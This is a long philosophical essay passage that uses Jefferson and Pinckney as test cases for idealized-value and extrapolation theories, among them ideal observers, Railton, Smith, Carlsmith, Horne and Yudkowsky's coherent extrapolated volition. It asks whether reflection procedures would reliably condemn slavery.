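In a 1952 article, Roderick Firth proposed that the reactions of an imagined ideal observer determine whether an act is right. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact and is omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. "Omnipercipient" means that he can vividly imagine all those facts, including what everyone involved is feeling, and "disinterested" means that he does not favor any particular person. The philosopher Kawall explains that, on theories of this kind, acts are right because the observer would favor them, so he does more than detect which acts are right.

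Firth's ideal observer would have no stake in Monticello and no special loyalty to Jefferson. He would know how Jefferson felt about his library and how the Fossetts felt about one another. With normal human sympathy, he would condemn slavery there.

Sympathy is essential, because someone who cared about nobody would also be impartial. Impartiality might not exclude racial prejudice either. A general preference for people with light skin does not single out any individual, so an observer could have it and still count as disinterested in Firth's sense. Firth has to rely on the word "normal" to exclude this preference, and many planters thought it was normal.

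Railton's account of moral rightness, which he keeps separate from his account of a person's good, deals with this more directly. He defines the right act as what people would rationally approve "were the interests of all potentially affected individuals counted equally" and everyone had full and vivid information. A person's interests are those their informed self would identify. He notes that members of a mistreated group may learn to want less than they have an interest in. So a planter's report that his slaves were content, even if true, would not show that slavery served their interests.

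By this standard slavery is plainly wrong, because the liberty and family life of more than two hundred people outweigh one household's comfort. Railton himself calls New World plantation slavery one of the most brutally exclusionary arrangements that ever existed.

Virginia's removal law and his creditors' claims make it harder to say what Jefferson should have done in 1814. But someone who counted everyone's interests equally would want him to give up a great deal else before he gave up on freeing the people he enslaved. In 1815 he sold nearly 6,500 books to Congress for $23,950 and used much of the money to pay creditors, then began buying books again. The Polish general Tadeusz Kościuszko, who died in 1817, left a will that allowed Jefferson to use Kościuszko's American property to buy and free slaves, including Jefferson's own. Jefferson declined to carry it out. He was right to expect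 legal trouble, since Kościuszko's relatives eventually won the estate in the Supreme Court, but an impartial advisor would probably have wanted him to try.

Railton does not think everyone has a reason to do what is right. He writes that he himself may have a duty to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of his ends or interests. In the same way, Jefferson could have a duty to free the people he enslaved although his fully informed self would advise against it, because having selfish desires does not excuse anyone from a duty.

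Firth and Railton would reach the same verdict on Pinckney, because neither consults the slaveholder's values and both count the enslaved by definition. That makes the condemnation reliable, but it also means that these theories judge what each founder did and do not extrapolate his values. If Pinckney asked why he should care about the judgment, Railton could tell him that it was impartial, but that might not persuade him.

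At the Convention, though, Pinckney did try to justify slavery, and he cited the practice of "all the world" rather than the profits of his own plantations. Railton observes that people have often given up their own interests for creeds presented as having a universal standpoint, and he describes ideology as "the respect partisans show to impartiality". By offering a general justification, Pinckney accepted that his own advantage was not enough, but not that enslaved people's interests counted as much as his.

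### Would all fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith, a philosopher at Princeton, tried to derive moral verdicts from what people would desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that a person has a reason to act only if all fully rational people would want the same thing in his circumstances. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) lists Smith's requirements for full rationality. Fully rational people have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They deliberate correctly and imaginatively, they are not depressed or apathetic, and they want their desires to fit together.

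Nothing on this list is about equality or liberty. If Smith was right, Jefferson and Pinckney could start with different values and end with the same ones, and it would not matter which founder we extrapolated.

Smith thought people could converge even though their tastes differ. He preferred beer to wine, but he could agree with a wine drinker that each of them should have what he likes, because their preferences are part of their circumstances. Sobel replies that ideals work differently, and he borrows an example from Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants himself not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. A planter might hold his ideal of a ranked household in the same way, and want to keep it even if he later felt like giving it up. The planter and the abolitionist have different ideals, and they would have to agree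 on them for everyone to converge.

Smith's main evidence for convergence was that moral argument has tended to bring people into agreement over time. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) gives the decline of slavery as an example of growing agreement. But Hassan objects that people also come to agree because a speaker is charming, because they are afraid to stand out, or because the other side is in no position to answer. He cites a 1930s experiment in which people in a dark room at first saw a spot of light move in very different ways. When they had to describe the movement to the group, their answers became more alike.

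The American case supports Hassan. In the thirty years before the Civil War, argument about slavery drove North and South further apart. The Union army settled the question, and most white southerners accepted the result because they had lost. Hassan also quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks the simplest explanation of abolition is that slavery was unjust. But injustice can't by itself explain why abolition came when it did, because slavery was just as unjust during the thousands of years when hardly anyone tried to abolish it.

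*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* also points out that Smith's test for moral facts seems to require unanimity among fully rational people, so a single dissenter could rule out a moral fact. Sobel considers someone who deliberates perfectly and then discovers that other rational people have ended up with different desires. On Smith's view, that person has no reasons at all. So if a fully rational Pinckney still wanted slaves, he would have no reason to keep them, and Coles would have no reason to free his.

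Coles's reasons are unlikely to have depended on Pinckney in this way. Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that people can be committed to a moral view without expecting every rational being to accept it. Coles did not need to know what an ideally rational South Carolinian would want before he set out for Illinois.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now calls his defense of convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises and still end up with different moral views. To show that one of them reasons badly, Smith would have to show that some of that philosopher's premises are not credible, and he found no way to do this without first assuming which moral view is correct. In 1994 he had blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could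 not define either fault neutrally. For example, we may want to call Calhoun arrogant for rejecting human equality, but if that is our only evidence of arrogance, we have assumed what we wanted to prove.

Smith has since tried another argument, based on what it takes to be an agent, a being that learns about the world and acts to satisfy its desires. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he argues that an ideal agent would have these abilities securely and not by luck. An agent's earlier self could sabotage his later self, so an ideal agent must want to preserve his own abilities. Other people could deceive or obstruct him, so his abilities are secure only if those people want not to interfere. Smith concludes that all ideal agents must want every agent to have these abilities, and must want not to interfere when others use them. Owning people means constantly interfering with their use of these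 abilities, so an ideal Pinckney would have to give up slaveholding.

A planter could accept most of this. He needs other people to leave him alone, but as long as the law and the slave patrols protect him, it does not follow that he must leave them alone. Smith could answer that such protection is never fully secure, and Jefferson, who feared a slave revolt, would probably have agreed. But fear might equally lead a planter to want more patrols. Smith rules out that response by requiring ideal agents to care about everyone's abilities. This builds the interests of the enslaved into his definition of an ideal agent, as Railton builds them into his definition of rightness.

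### Can one mind compare both lives?

The informed Jefferson and Firth's observer both have to know what very different lives are like from the inside. Connie Rosati and Sobel argued in the 1990s that this might be impossible. As Shemmer summarizes their objection, a fully informed person would have to experience events as people with quite different lives do. To compare those experiences, he would have to take up conflicting points of view at the same time. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another one would have been like as his first.

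Suppose an informed Jefferson tries to learn what life was like for Jame Hubbard by living through it himself, including the flogging Jefferson ordered when Hubbard ran away from his work as a nail maker. If Jefferson remembers being the master of Monticello, he knows during the flogging that he will soon be back in his library, a reassurance Hubbard didn't have. If he forgets who he is, he may feel what Hubbard felt, but he can't compare it with a master's life until his memory returns, and by then he is looking back on it as a master.

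This may not be a serious problem for a theory of Jefferson's own good. He has to compare only the lives that were open to him, such as life as a planter, a bankrupt, or a farmer who hired free labor, and he was never going to be a slave. But limiting the comparison to those lives leaves out the experience of being a slave, which is the one most likely to change the advice.

A theory of right and wrong has to compare the interests of masters with those of slaves. Railton assumes that informed people could say whether it would matter more to them to have one interest satisfied as one person or a different interest satisfied as another. Rosati and Sobel give good reason to doubt that anyone could do this exactly, but a rough comparison is enough for slavery. We can see that losing one's children is worse than losing a wine cellar without experiencing both lives at once, and Hubbard ran away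 again after he had learned what the punishment was. The objection has more force in close cases, such as whether an old man with no relatives nearby would be better off free if he had to leave Virginia.

### Why improve him at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* questions the practice of improving people before consulting them. As Sobel describes it, Enoch compares this to repairing a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would need to repair it. Similarly, improving Jefferson makes sense if there is an independent truth about what he should do and a better Jefferson would be more likely to find it. If his desires determine what is good for him, Enoch sees no reason to prefer his improved desires to the ones he had.

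Enoch suspects that philosophers appeal to idealized versions of people because people's actual desires give unacceptable answers. That suspicion is reasonable in Jefferson's case. His actual desires favored keeping his slaves, and few of us would ask what an idealized Jefferson would want if we found that acceptable.

Sobel defends improvement on behalf of subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires make things good for him. He asks how we would find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. We might have him clear his palate between samples and change the order in which he tastes them. These steps would only ensure that he knew what each flavor tasted like. We could take them without knowing the answer in advance or believing that one flavor was truly best. In Sobel's view, full information does the same for larger choices. Someone who wants a thing only because he has a false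 picture of it does not, in one sense, want the thing itself.

A planter is in this position if he wants a household of loyal dependents and wrongly believes he has one. Telling him the truth lets us find out what he wants without replacing his values with ours.

Sobel's reply seems right, but it supports only correcting Jefferson's beliefs. If Jefferson saw Monticello exactly as it was and still wanted it, Sobel's argument would give us no reason to weaken that desire or improve his character. Sobel also limits his argument to a person's well-being. Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

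Railton can answer part of Enoch's challenge differently. He says that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make clear fluids good for him, and that the informed Lonnie wants him to have them because of those facts. So the advisor tracks an independent truth, as a watch tracks the time. In Jefferson's case that truth is about his tastes, debts and attachments, and an advisor could get all of it right without learning whether slavery was wrong.

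The table applies each theory to both men. Its conclusions about what is good for the men themselves assume that they would still put their estates first after learning the facts.

| Theory | Question answered | What is built in | Verdict on Jefferson | Verdict on Pinckney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed advisor | What is good for him? | Full information and his own concerns | Probably keep his slaves | Probably keep his slaves |
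| Cognitive psychotherapy | Which of his desires are rational? | Repeated, vivid exposure to the facts of his time | His love of Monticello probably survives; his dislike of racial mixture might not | His desire for slaves probably survives |
| Ideal observer | Is slavery right? | Impartiality and normal sympathy | Slavery is wrong | Slavery is wrong |
| Social point of view | Is slavery right? | Equal weight for everyone's interests | Wrong, even if it is good for him | Wrong, even if it is good for him |
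| Convergence (Smith's 1994 view) | What does anyone have reason to do? | True beliefs and coherent desires | A reason to free people only if all rational people would agree | If he still disagrees when fully rational, nobody has such a reason |
| Ethics of agency (Smith's 2025 view) | What does anyone have reason to do? | A desire that all agents have their abilities and use them freely | Give up slaveholding | Give up slaveholding |

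## Does the choice of reflection procedure change the answer?

Theories of idealized values list the improvements a founder should receive, but most don't specify how. Somebody has to decide what he learns first, whom he talks to, how long he reflects and whether he may refuse the result. If these choices could turn the same Jefferson into either an emancipator or a contented slaveholder, there may be no single answer to what he would want on reflection.

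### What does he learn first?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that full information would lead a person to just one set of values. He could become fully informed in many ways, each giving him the same facts, novels and experiences in a different order, and he thinks the order might greatly change what he ended up valuing.

In ordinary life, people's values can already depend on whom they happen to meet. In Carlsmith's example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might now care about other things.

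A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen to a slaveholder. Suppose a man like Jefferson gives liberty a weight of 5 and property a weight of 3. He also fears that freed people and whites would slaughter one another. That fear weighs 4 times *p*, where *p* is how probable he thinks the slaughter is. He frees his slaves if liberty outweighs property and fear together:

5 > 3 + 4*p*

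He therefore frees them whenever *p* is below 0.5. If he thinks slaughter is likely and puts *p* at 0.8, he keeps them, by 6.2 to 5. If he learns that the true figure is 0.1, he frees them, by 5 to 3.4. So far the order makes no difference, because he will free them no matter when he learns the truth.

Now suppose that his decisions also change his values. Each decision moves one point to whichever of liberty and property wins from the one that loses. This assumption is plausible because a man who keeps his slaves for another year gets more used to the comfort and has more to justify. If he decides while he still believes that *p* is 0.8, he keeps his slaves, and liberty and property both become 4. When he later learns that *p* is only 0.1, he still keeps them, by 4.4 to 4.

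| Man | What happens | Liberty | Property and fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson-like | Decides while *p* = 0.8 | 5 | 3 + 3.2 = 6.2 | Keeps them |
| Jefferson-like | Learns *p* = 0.1 before deciding | 5 | 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 | Frees them |
| Jefferson-like | Decides at *p* = 0.8, then learns *p* = 0.1 | 4 | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 | Keeps them |
| Pinckney-like | Learns *p* = 0.1 before deciding | 1 | 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 | Keeps them |
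| Pinckney-like | Decides at *p* = 0.8, then learns *p* = 0.1 | 0 | 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 | Keeps them |

After that one early decision, no evidence about the danger could make the Jefferson-like man free anyone, because even if he became certain that there would be no slaughter, liberty would only equal property. If he had learned the truth first and freed the people he enslaved, liberty would have risen to 6 and property would have fallen to 2. He would then have stood by his choice even if somebody had wrongly persuaded him that *p* was 0.8, because 6 still exceeds 5.2.

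The man like Pinckney starts with liberty at 1 and keeps his slaves under either order of learning. The order matters only for someone whose values are fairly evenly balanced, as Jefferson's may have been.

By the time Coles wrote to him in 1814, the real Jefferson had kept his slaves for fifty years while mistakenly believing that emancipation without removal would end in a war of extermination. Whoever runs the extrapolation must therefore choose when in his life to correct that belief. The Jefferson of 1784, who tried to keep slavery out of the West, might respond to the correction differently from the Jefferson of 1820, who wanted slavery to spread there.

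One remedy is to give him all the facts before he decides anything, and another is to undo any change in his values caused by a mistaken decision. Either would work in the calculation, but in a real life it is hard to say where the undoing should stop. Jefferson grew attached to Monticello while slaves built and ran it. If the extrapolation removes every attachment that grew out of slaveholding, it may remove much of who he was.

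Giving him the facts first has a different problem, because some of what he must take in would change his values directly. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns it would do the same to him might call it brainwashing, but after reading it he would call it insight. Asking him can't settle whether his idealized self should read the book, because his answer depends on whether he has already read it.

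The order in which a founder reads the arguments might change his conclusion about slavery. Full information includes both George Fitzhugh's defense of slavery and Frederick Douglass's case against it, and a planter who read Fitzhugh first might read Douglass with replies already in mind. Correcting Fitzhugh's factual errors would not remove this problem.

Carlsmith considers a test for telling persuasion from manipulation. If a method could have convinced someone of anything at all, that counts against it. But people would also have loved different home towns and families if they had grown up elsewhere. The test would count against Jefferson's attachment to a planter's life, which he owed to his birth, but also against his love for his daughters.

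A computer model gives some idea of how often the route could matter. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated agents who each started with opinions on some of seven sentences. Randomly generated arguments connected the sentences. Each agent repeatedly adjusted a theory to fit its opinions, then its opinions to fit the theory, until neither needed to change. Where two adjustments were equally good, the program followed both. In 13,621 cases, an agent reached at least one state that met the model's full standard for reflective equilibrium. In nearly a quarter of those cases, it could reach more than one from the same starting opinions.

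These agents learned no new facts and had no experiences, so their results differed only because of ties between equally good adjustments. Freivogel expects realistic cases, with far more than seven sentences, to produce more end points, and Jefferson's opinions about slavery alone would fill many more than seven.

### Who reflects with him?

Yudkowsky's condition "had grown up farther together" adds other people's influence to the extrapolation. He acknowledged that people might not want every influence included, and doubted that they would want the extrapolation to search out the most appealing trash-talk television.

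In CEV, the other people are the rest of humanity. If we extrapolate only one founder, we have to choose who those people are, and there are at least three obvious candidates.

If Jefferson matured for another fifty years among Virginia planters like those who signed the proslavery petitions of 1784 and 1785, he would keep hearing from friends that emancipation meant famine and murder. He had also decided to wait for the owners' consent, and only owners would be there to press him to stop waiting. The result would still be uncertain, because Robert Carter and George Wythe, who both freed people they had enslaved, were Virginians too. But Carter's neighbors treated him as a danger, and he moved to Baltimore.

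If his company were all free Americans, Jefferson would meet Quakers, and New Englanders who had ended slavery without the disaster he feared. He would also meet Benjamin Banneker again, but few other free black people. The 1790 census counted only about 60,000, fewer than one in fifty of the free population. This company would include more opponents of slavery, but they might not prevail. When free men from twelve states debated slavery at the Constitutional Convention in 1787, several condemned it, but the convention still agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808.

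The largest group Jefferson could reflect with would include enslaved people. He already spent most of his life among them, and it did not make him free them. They could rarely tell him what they thought without risking punishment or sale. If the extrapolation only adds fifty more years under those conditions, he may learn very little.

If everyone could instead speak safely, Jame Hubbard could explain why he ran away again after the flogging, and Jefferson could not send anyone to bring him back. Jefferson would also face the kind of resistance that Elizabeth Anderson thinks corrected what argument could not. But this procedure suspends slavery within the extrapolation to find out whether Jefferson would reject it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes the general problem that the early steps of idealizing a group can change the balance of power within it.

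That is a real change, but it does not seem unfair. A threat to sell someone's children is neither evidence nor argument, so there is no more reason for an extrapolation to preserve it than to preserve a false belief. Pinckney could still object that he never agreed to discuss his property with the people he owned, and anyone who overrules him has already decided that those people's opinions matter.

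Better conversation might not bring these people to agreement either. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter modeled a community whose members try to bring their beliefs into reflective equilibrium. The model guaranteed that each member would reach an equilibrium, but getting the community to settle on a small number of equilibria proved "surprisingly difficult".

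### Could the majority vote to leave the enslaved out?

Including everyone in an extrapolation does not ensure that everyone stays included. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of humanity has one coherent set of wishes and the other 20% has another. The 80% might vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up as selfish as the 80%. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV.

The proportions are close to those of the United States in 1790, when slightly less than a fifth of the population was enslaved. The free majority was much less united than Yudkowsky's 80%, so an extrapolation of all Americans might well have protected the minority. But the opposite result is also plausible, since the free majority ran a government in which enslaved people had no vote.

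Yudkowsky refuses to write a list of inalienable rights into the starting procedure. He thinks that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong, and that programmers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world. American history gives his caution some support. The first ten amendments to the Constitution freed no slaves, and in 1857 Chief Justice Roger Taney used one of them to protect masters' property in slaves. If a founder had written his own list of rights into the procedure, he might have made his mistakes permanent.

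That is little comfort to the people whom a majority might vote to enslave. Arbital's later account of CEV takes up almost exactly this case. It supposes that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would choose a world where they could own artificial thinking beings as slaves, so long as they themselves were in the slaveowning class. Arbital suggests the following safeguard:

1. Extrapolate everyone, and let the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project accept or reject the result.
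2. If they reject it, repeat the extrapolation without those parts of people's minds that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
3. Let the contributors' extrapolated wishes accept or reject the new result, and shut the system down if they reject it too.

The idea behind the second step is that people who think it acceptable to disregard others can't fairly complain when others exclude them in the same way.

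This filter would probably exclude a master who cared only about the labor he could get. It might not exclude the honorable patriarch, who sincerely wants his slaves to be well fed and happy but denies that they should choose for themselves. Whether he passes depends on whether the filter requires caring about what people want as well as about their welfare. The contributors' vote also has a weakness, because in a version run in 1787, the contributors might be the delegates in Philadelphia, nearly half of whom owned slaves.

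A commenter on Arbital lists alternatives to starting with equal votes, such as weighting people by their current influence or including everyone who has ever lived. He also argues that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would give each person enough influence that they have no reason to walk out. The Constitutional Convention worked somewhat like that. Pinckney's colleagues could threaten to stay out of the Union, and they won protection for the slave trade. The enslaved had nothing to withhold from the delegates, so such a rule would have given them very little influence.

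Arbital's reply about other powerless people, such as small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, also applies to the enslaved, who will live in the future that the procedure shapes. Ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead. That is a good reason to include the enslaved, but a slaveholder would accept it only if he cared about fairness.

Including enslaved people in a collective procedure changes the group's verdict more reliably than it changes Pinckney's view. Their votes could block slavery even if he still wanted it. When the question is what one founder would want, other people's views affect the answer only if they change his mind.

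### May he refuse the result?

Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, which they might well want to prevent. Emancipation and interracial marriage would shock them, and so would *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV, which he also imagines them watching.

Jefferson in particular might approve of emancipation and still be appalled by what came after it. He wanted slavery to end and freed people to leave the country. He would see that their descendants had stayed as citizens, and that black and white people in Virginia had been free to marry each other since 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban.

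Yudkowsky thinks even a good future is certain to horrify people today in some way, because improving on the present means changing things they take for granted. If Yudkowsky is right, Jefferson's horror would prove neither that the extrapolation had gone wrong nor that it had gone right, since Jefferson would be just as horrified by a procedure that simply replaced his values with someone else's.

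There is a good argument for giving the founder a veto. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life nobody should claim to act on a friend's extrapolated wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He reasons that people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for others' "own good".

But this rule protects Fred from people who want to run his life, whereas Jefferson was running the lives of more than two hundred other people. His refusal to listen to his extrapolated self might settle what he reads or how he prays, but not whether Joseph Fossett's children go to auction, because the friend's rule would apply to the Fossetts too, and they had certainly not agreed.

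Yudkowsky considers a more limited check, called a Last Judge, for an AI that acts on CEV. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to review the extrapolated outcome before the AI carried it out. The judge would answer only 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop, and could not ask for changes. Arbital suggests putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

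The restriction exists because anyone who can see and adjust the outcome will be tempted to make it more to their liking. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks might build a CEV, look at the future it proposes, and be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in combat. But if they never look, they can't catch a real malfunction that would destroy them.

A single digit would capture Jefferson's views poorly, because he would have to accept or reject the future as a whole, including both emancipation and interracial marriage. A 0 from him could mean that he wanted slavery back, or only that he wanted black people to leave. Pinckney might return 0 simply because the future included black citizens. A more tolerant judge would be safer, but white Virginians in 1800 might have thought Jefferson very tolerant already, and Hubbard would have chosen someone else.

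Yudkowsky also proposes trusting a distantly extrapolated self's warnings further than its instructions. He imagines that our unimaginably far-extrapolated selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't yet understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but perhaps a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. By this rule, even a very distant extrapolation of Jefferson could tell the real Jefferson to stop selling people, but it would need to give a reason he could follow before telling him how to organize a multiracial republic.

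The founder could also approve the extrapolation one stage at a time. The commenter who raised the problem of power suggests small steps, with the person at each step endorsing the next. Yudkowsky would similarly use the wishes people reach after long education and argument to decide whether to trust wishes they can't yet understand. A Jefferson who had lived for years among free black neighbors could then judge the America of 2000 with more knowledge than a man who had only glimpsed it. But if the man of 1800 must approve every step, he could refuse to meet those neighbors.

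A founder has less reason to trust an extrapolation the farther it runs. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, and can explain their appeal only by vaguely comparing them to abstract jazz. Carlsmith doesn't know whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. Coles rejected slavery as a student, so a founder would not need a mind like that to do the same. An extrapolation that stopped much earlier could answer the question about slavery without arriving at such strange values.

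Even a sound argument may fail to persuade the real founder. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that an argument might persuade someone after millions of years of reflection but not if he heard it today. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Jefferson would be easier to reach than the priest because he had understood the argument against slavery for decades. He would mostly need to hear responses to his reasons for waiting to act on it.

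### Who chooses the procedure?

The founder's own values are the obvious basis for choices about order, company and distance, since an extrapolation is supposed to develop those values. This could mean his current values or the values he would have after improvement, and Carlsmith finds serious problems with both.

The actual founder may have no settled preference among reflection procedures, so using the one he prefers may not be possible. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob, whose choice of procedure varies with the weather, what he had for breakfast and which books he has read. Asking Bob which of these choices best represents him doesn't help if that answer varies too, just as telling people who disagree about voting rules to vote using the best rule doesn't resolve their disagreement.

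A founder with a firm preference about how to reflect could be worse, because he might choose a procedure that protected his mistakes. Nobody could correct him, since his preference would define what counts as a correction. The congressmen who voted to set aside antislavery petitions preferred a procedure that kept slavery out of debate. Forethought expects many people to want reflection that can never lead them away from some favored belief, much as politicians choose advisors who already share their outlook. Pinckney, for example, might gladly accept an advisor who could question any of his beliefs except those about property.

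The reply that Pinckney wouldn't choose such an advisor if he were wiser is circular. It relies on his idealized values to choose the procedure, but we need a procedure to find out what those values are. Yudkowsky makes the same point with an invented word, saying that nobody can ask how he would define "flongy" if he were flongier.

Carlsmith thinks a reflection procedure should have to do more than win the approval of the person it produces, because that test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because he would think it had shown him the value of paperclips. Similarly, Calhoun could approve of the reading and politics that convinced him slavery was good, and the Grimké sisters could approve of what convinced them it was evil.

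Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checks. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might have found a mistake.

Yudkowsky's practical answer is to begin with a reasonable definition and let the extrapolated people improve it. They would first learn more and think faster, then choose a better account of wisdom, then use that account to choose the next. He admits that different starting definitions might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. That seems reasonable if the end points differ about art or leisure.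 But if one of them permits slavery, Hubbard and Pinckney would disagree about whether it is a nice place to live.

### Jefferson chooses among his better selves

Alex Horne, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, accepts that a person may have many ideal selves and asks which one that person should follow. His example is Greenie, a woman who cares about the environment along with health, friends and interesting work. With full information and consistent values, she might become a marine biologist, a green-technology banker or an eco-terrorist. Each of these selves develops from something she values now, and some would find the others repulsive.

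Jefferson could have at least three extrapolated selves. One frees his slaves and lives more modestly, one keeps them at Monticello as a patriarch who never sells anyone, and one uses his will to free everyone he enslaves. All three are consistent and know that emancipation would not cause a war of extermination. They differ in which of Jefferson's concerns they have kept and how much weight they give each one.

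Horne first considers letting the ideal selves vote by ranking the options and awarding points, as in some elections. Horne suspects that moderate options would usually win because extreme ones would cancel out. For Jefferson, the moderate option might be Washington's, which was to keep his slaves until he died and free them in his will. That would give Jefferson the third verdict late, and only if his debts allowed it.

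Horne rejects the vote among ideal selves for other reasons. Nobody could work out the result in time to act on it, and a person might see no reason to obey a majority of selves who reached the same decision on conflicting grounds. Horne proposes instead that the actual person do what his preferred ideal self would want, meaning the self he would pick if he could survey them all. That self then acts like a trustee, who uses his own judgment about what is best rather than simply carrying out the person's present wishes.

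The actual self has "complete freedom" in choosing among the candidates, even though the reason for improving people was that they are often ignorant and weak-willed. Horne's defense is that the candidates have already had their ignorance and inconsistency removed. Choosing among them is like choosing which good life to lead, and that may as well be up to the person who has to live it.

Letting the present person choose among their ideal selves is attractive when Greenie is deciding between biology and banking. In Jefferson's case, it leaves the decision about slavery to the slaveholder, with his debts, his habits and his love of Monticello. Patrick Henry might choose the self who could live without slaves, because he was ashamed that he could not. Jefferson could recognize the patriarch as the man he had described to Angelica Church. Pinckney would have even less reason to choose an emancipator,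 if any of his ideal selves were one.

Horne does not think people will always pick the self most like them. Greenie might see the eco-terrorist self and feel she had been looking for it all along. A young Jefferson might have felt the same about an emancipator, as Coles did when he was a student. But if a procedure frees enslaved people only when their owner happens to find the idea exciting, they depend on his mood much as they did before.

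Horne could fairly reply that the proposal concerns what a person has reason to do and what is good for him. It does not imply that Jefferson's choice would make slavery right, any more than Greenie's choice would make terrorism right. This reply defends the proposal as a theory of Jefferson's reasons, but anyone who wanted to act on an extrapolation would still need a way to protect the people Jefferson owned.

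Carlsmith gives the actual person even more freedom. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. By the same reasoning, Henry could disown an idealized self who kept his slaves, but Pinckney could also ignore one who freed them.

### Would most procedures still reject slavery?

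These difficulties might matter little if nearly every sensible procedure gave the same answer about slavery. Carlsmith, who raises most of them, also offers this reply. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but few would want to eat as many bricks as they could or fill the universe with helium, and they would agree that those goals were mistakes for him. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Likewise, there may be clear answers about what a person would want even if no single procedure is correct.

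*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes AI alignment researchers who regularly say that it shouldn't matter who does their job, provided they do it correctly, because every correct approach should produce the same result. If the same were true of founders' reflection, the order of Jefferson's reading and the choice of his companions would not affect his final view of slavery. But the researchers are describing what they hope to achieve, which is not evidence that slaveholders' reflection would converge.

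Freivogel's simulations support a more modest expectation, that reflection reduces disagreement without eliminating it. Among pairs of agents with random starting opinions, only 7% could combine their opinions without contradiction before reflection, but 31% could afterward. In one set of arguments, 1,143 starting positions led to just 22 final ones. Yet when the starting positions covered the whole possible range, some agents ended up accepting each sentence and others rejecting it, and "masters may hold slaves" could be one of those sentences.

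Every country eventually abolished slavery, but this is weak evidence about what Pinckney would have concluded in his study. Forethought offers several explanations for modern moral agreement that don't depend on people reasoning their way to the same view. Britain pressed other countries to give up slavery, industrial economies may favor liberal values, and countries that conform benefit from trade. Some of the agreement may even be an accident of who industrialized first and who won the major wars. These explanations don't rule out that reflection also played a part.

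Still, slavery is an easier question than the one Moorhouse and MacAskill ask, which is whether people would agree on what makes a future nearly as good as possible. That might require agreement about exactly which experiences are best, while people can reject slavery and disagree about nearly everything else. The enslaved also had a strong wish not to be owned, and it is hard to think of any fact or argument that would have changed most of their minds, however long they reflected. Any procedure that gives their views real weight therefore starts with a large, stable objection to slavery.

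Jefferson's judgment that slavery is wrong seems likely to survive most procedures, since he held it for fifty years while living among planters, who were unlikely to encourage it. He also continued to want abolition, though whether he would still want freed people to leave probably depends on how far the extrapolation runs. Whether he would free his own slaves depends much more on the procedure. He might free them if he learned the truth early and had to answer to Coles and Hubbard, but might not if he reflected among his neighbors or chose the ideal self he found most agreeable.

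Pinckney's answer depends less on the procedure, but this offers little reassurance, because he would probably keep his slaves under most procedures. Learning new facts in a different order would do little to change his mind if he started out giving almost no weight to other people's liberty. His best chance of changing would be to live for years among the people he owned, on terms that let them refuse him, but he would never have chosen a procedure like that for himself.

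## Does condemning slavery show that a procedure can be trusted?

Pinckney would never have chosen to live for years among people who were free to refuse his orders, but someone designing a reflection procedure could choose it for him. If he opposed slavery afterward, the designer might conclude that the procedure works and that we should use it to improve our own values too.

This argument is appealing because extrapolation is usually hard to check, but with slavery we have an answer to compare the result with. A commenter on *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, a LessWrong post, points out that a CEV might not match anything an actual person wants, and asks how anyone could tell a correct procedure from one with a bug. The commenter imagines a machine concluding that we should all walk around with watermelons on our feet, because we would want this if we thought together long enough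 about footwear.

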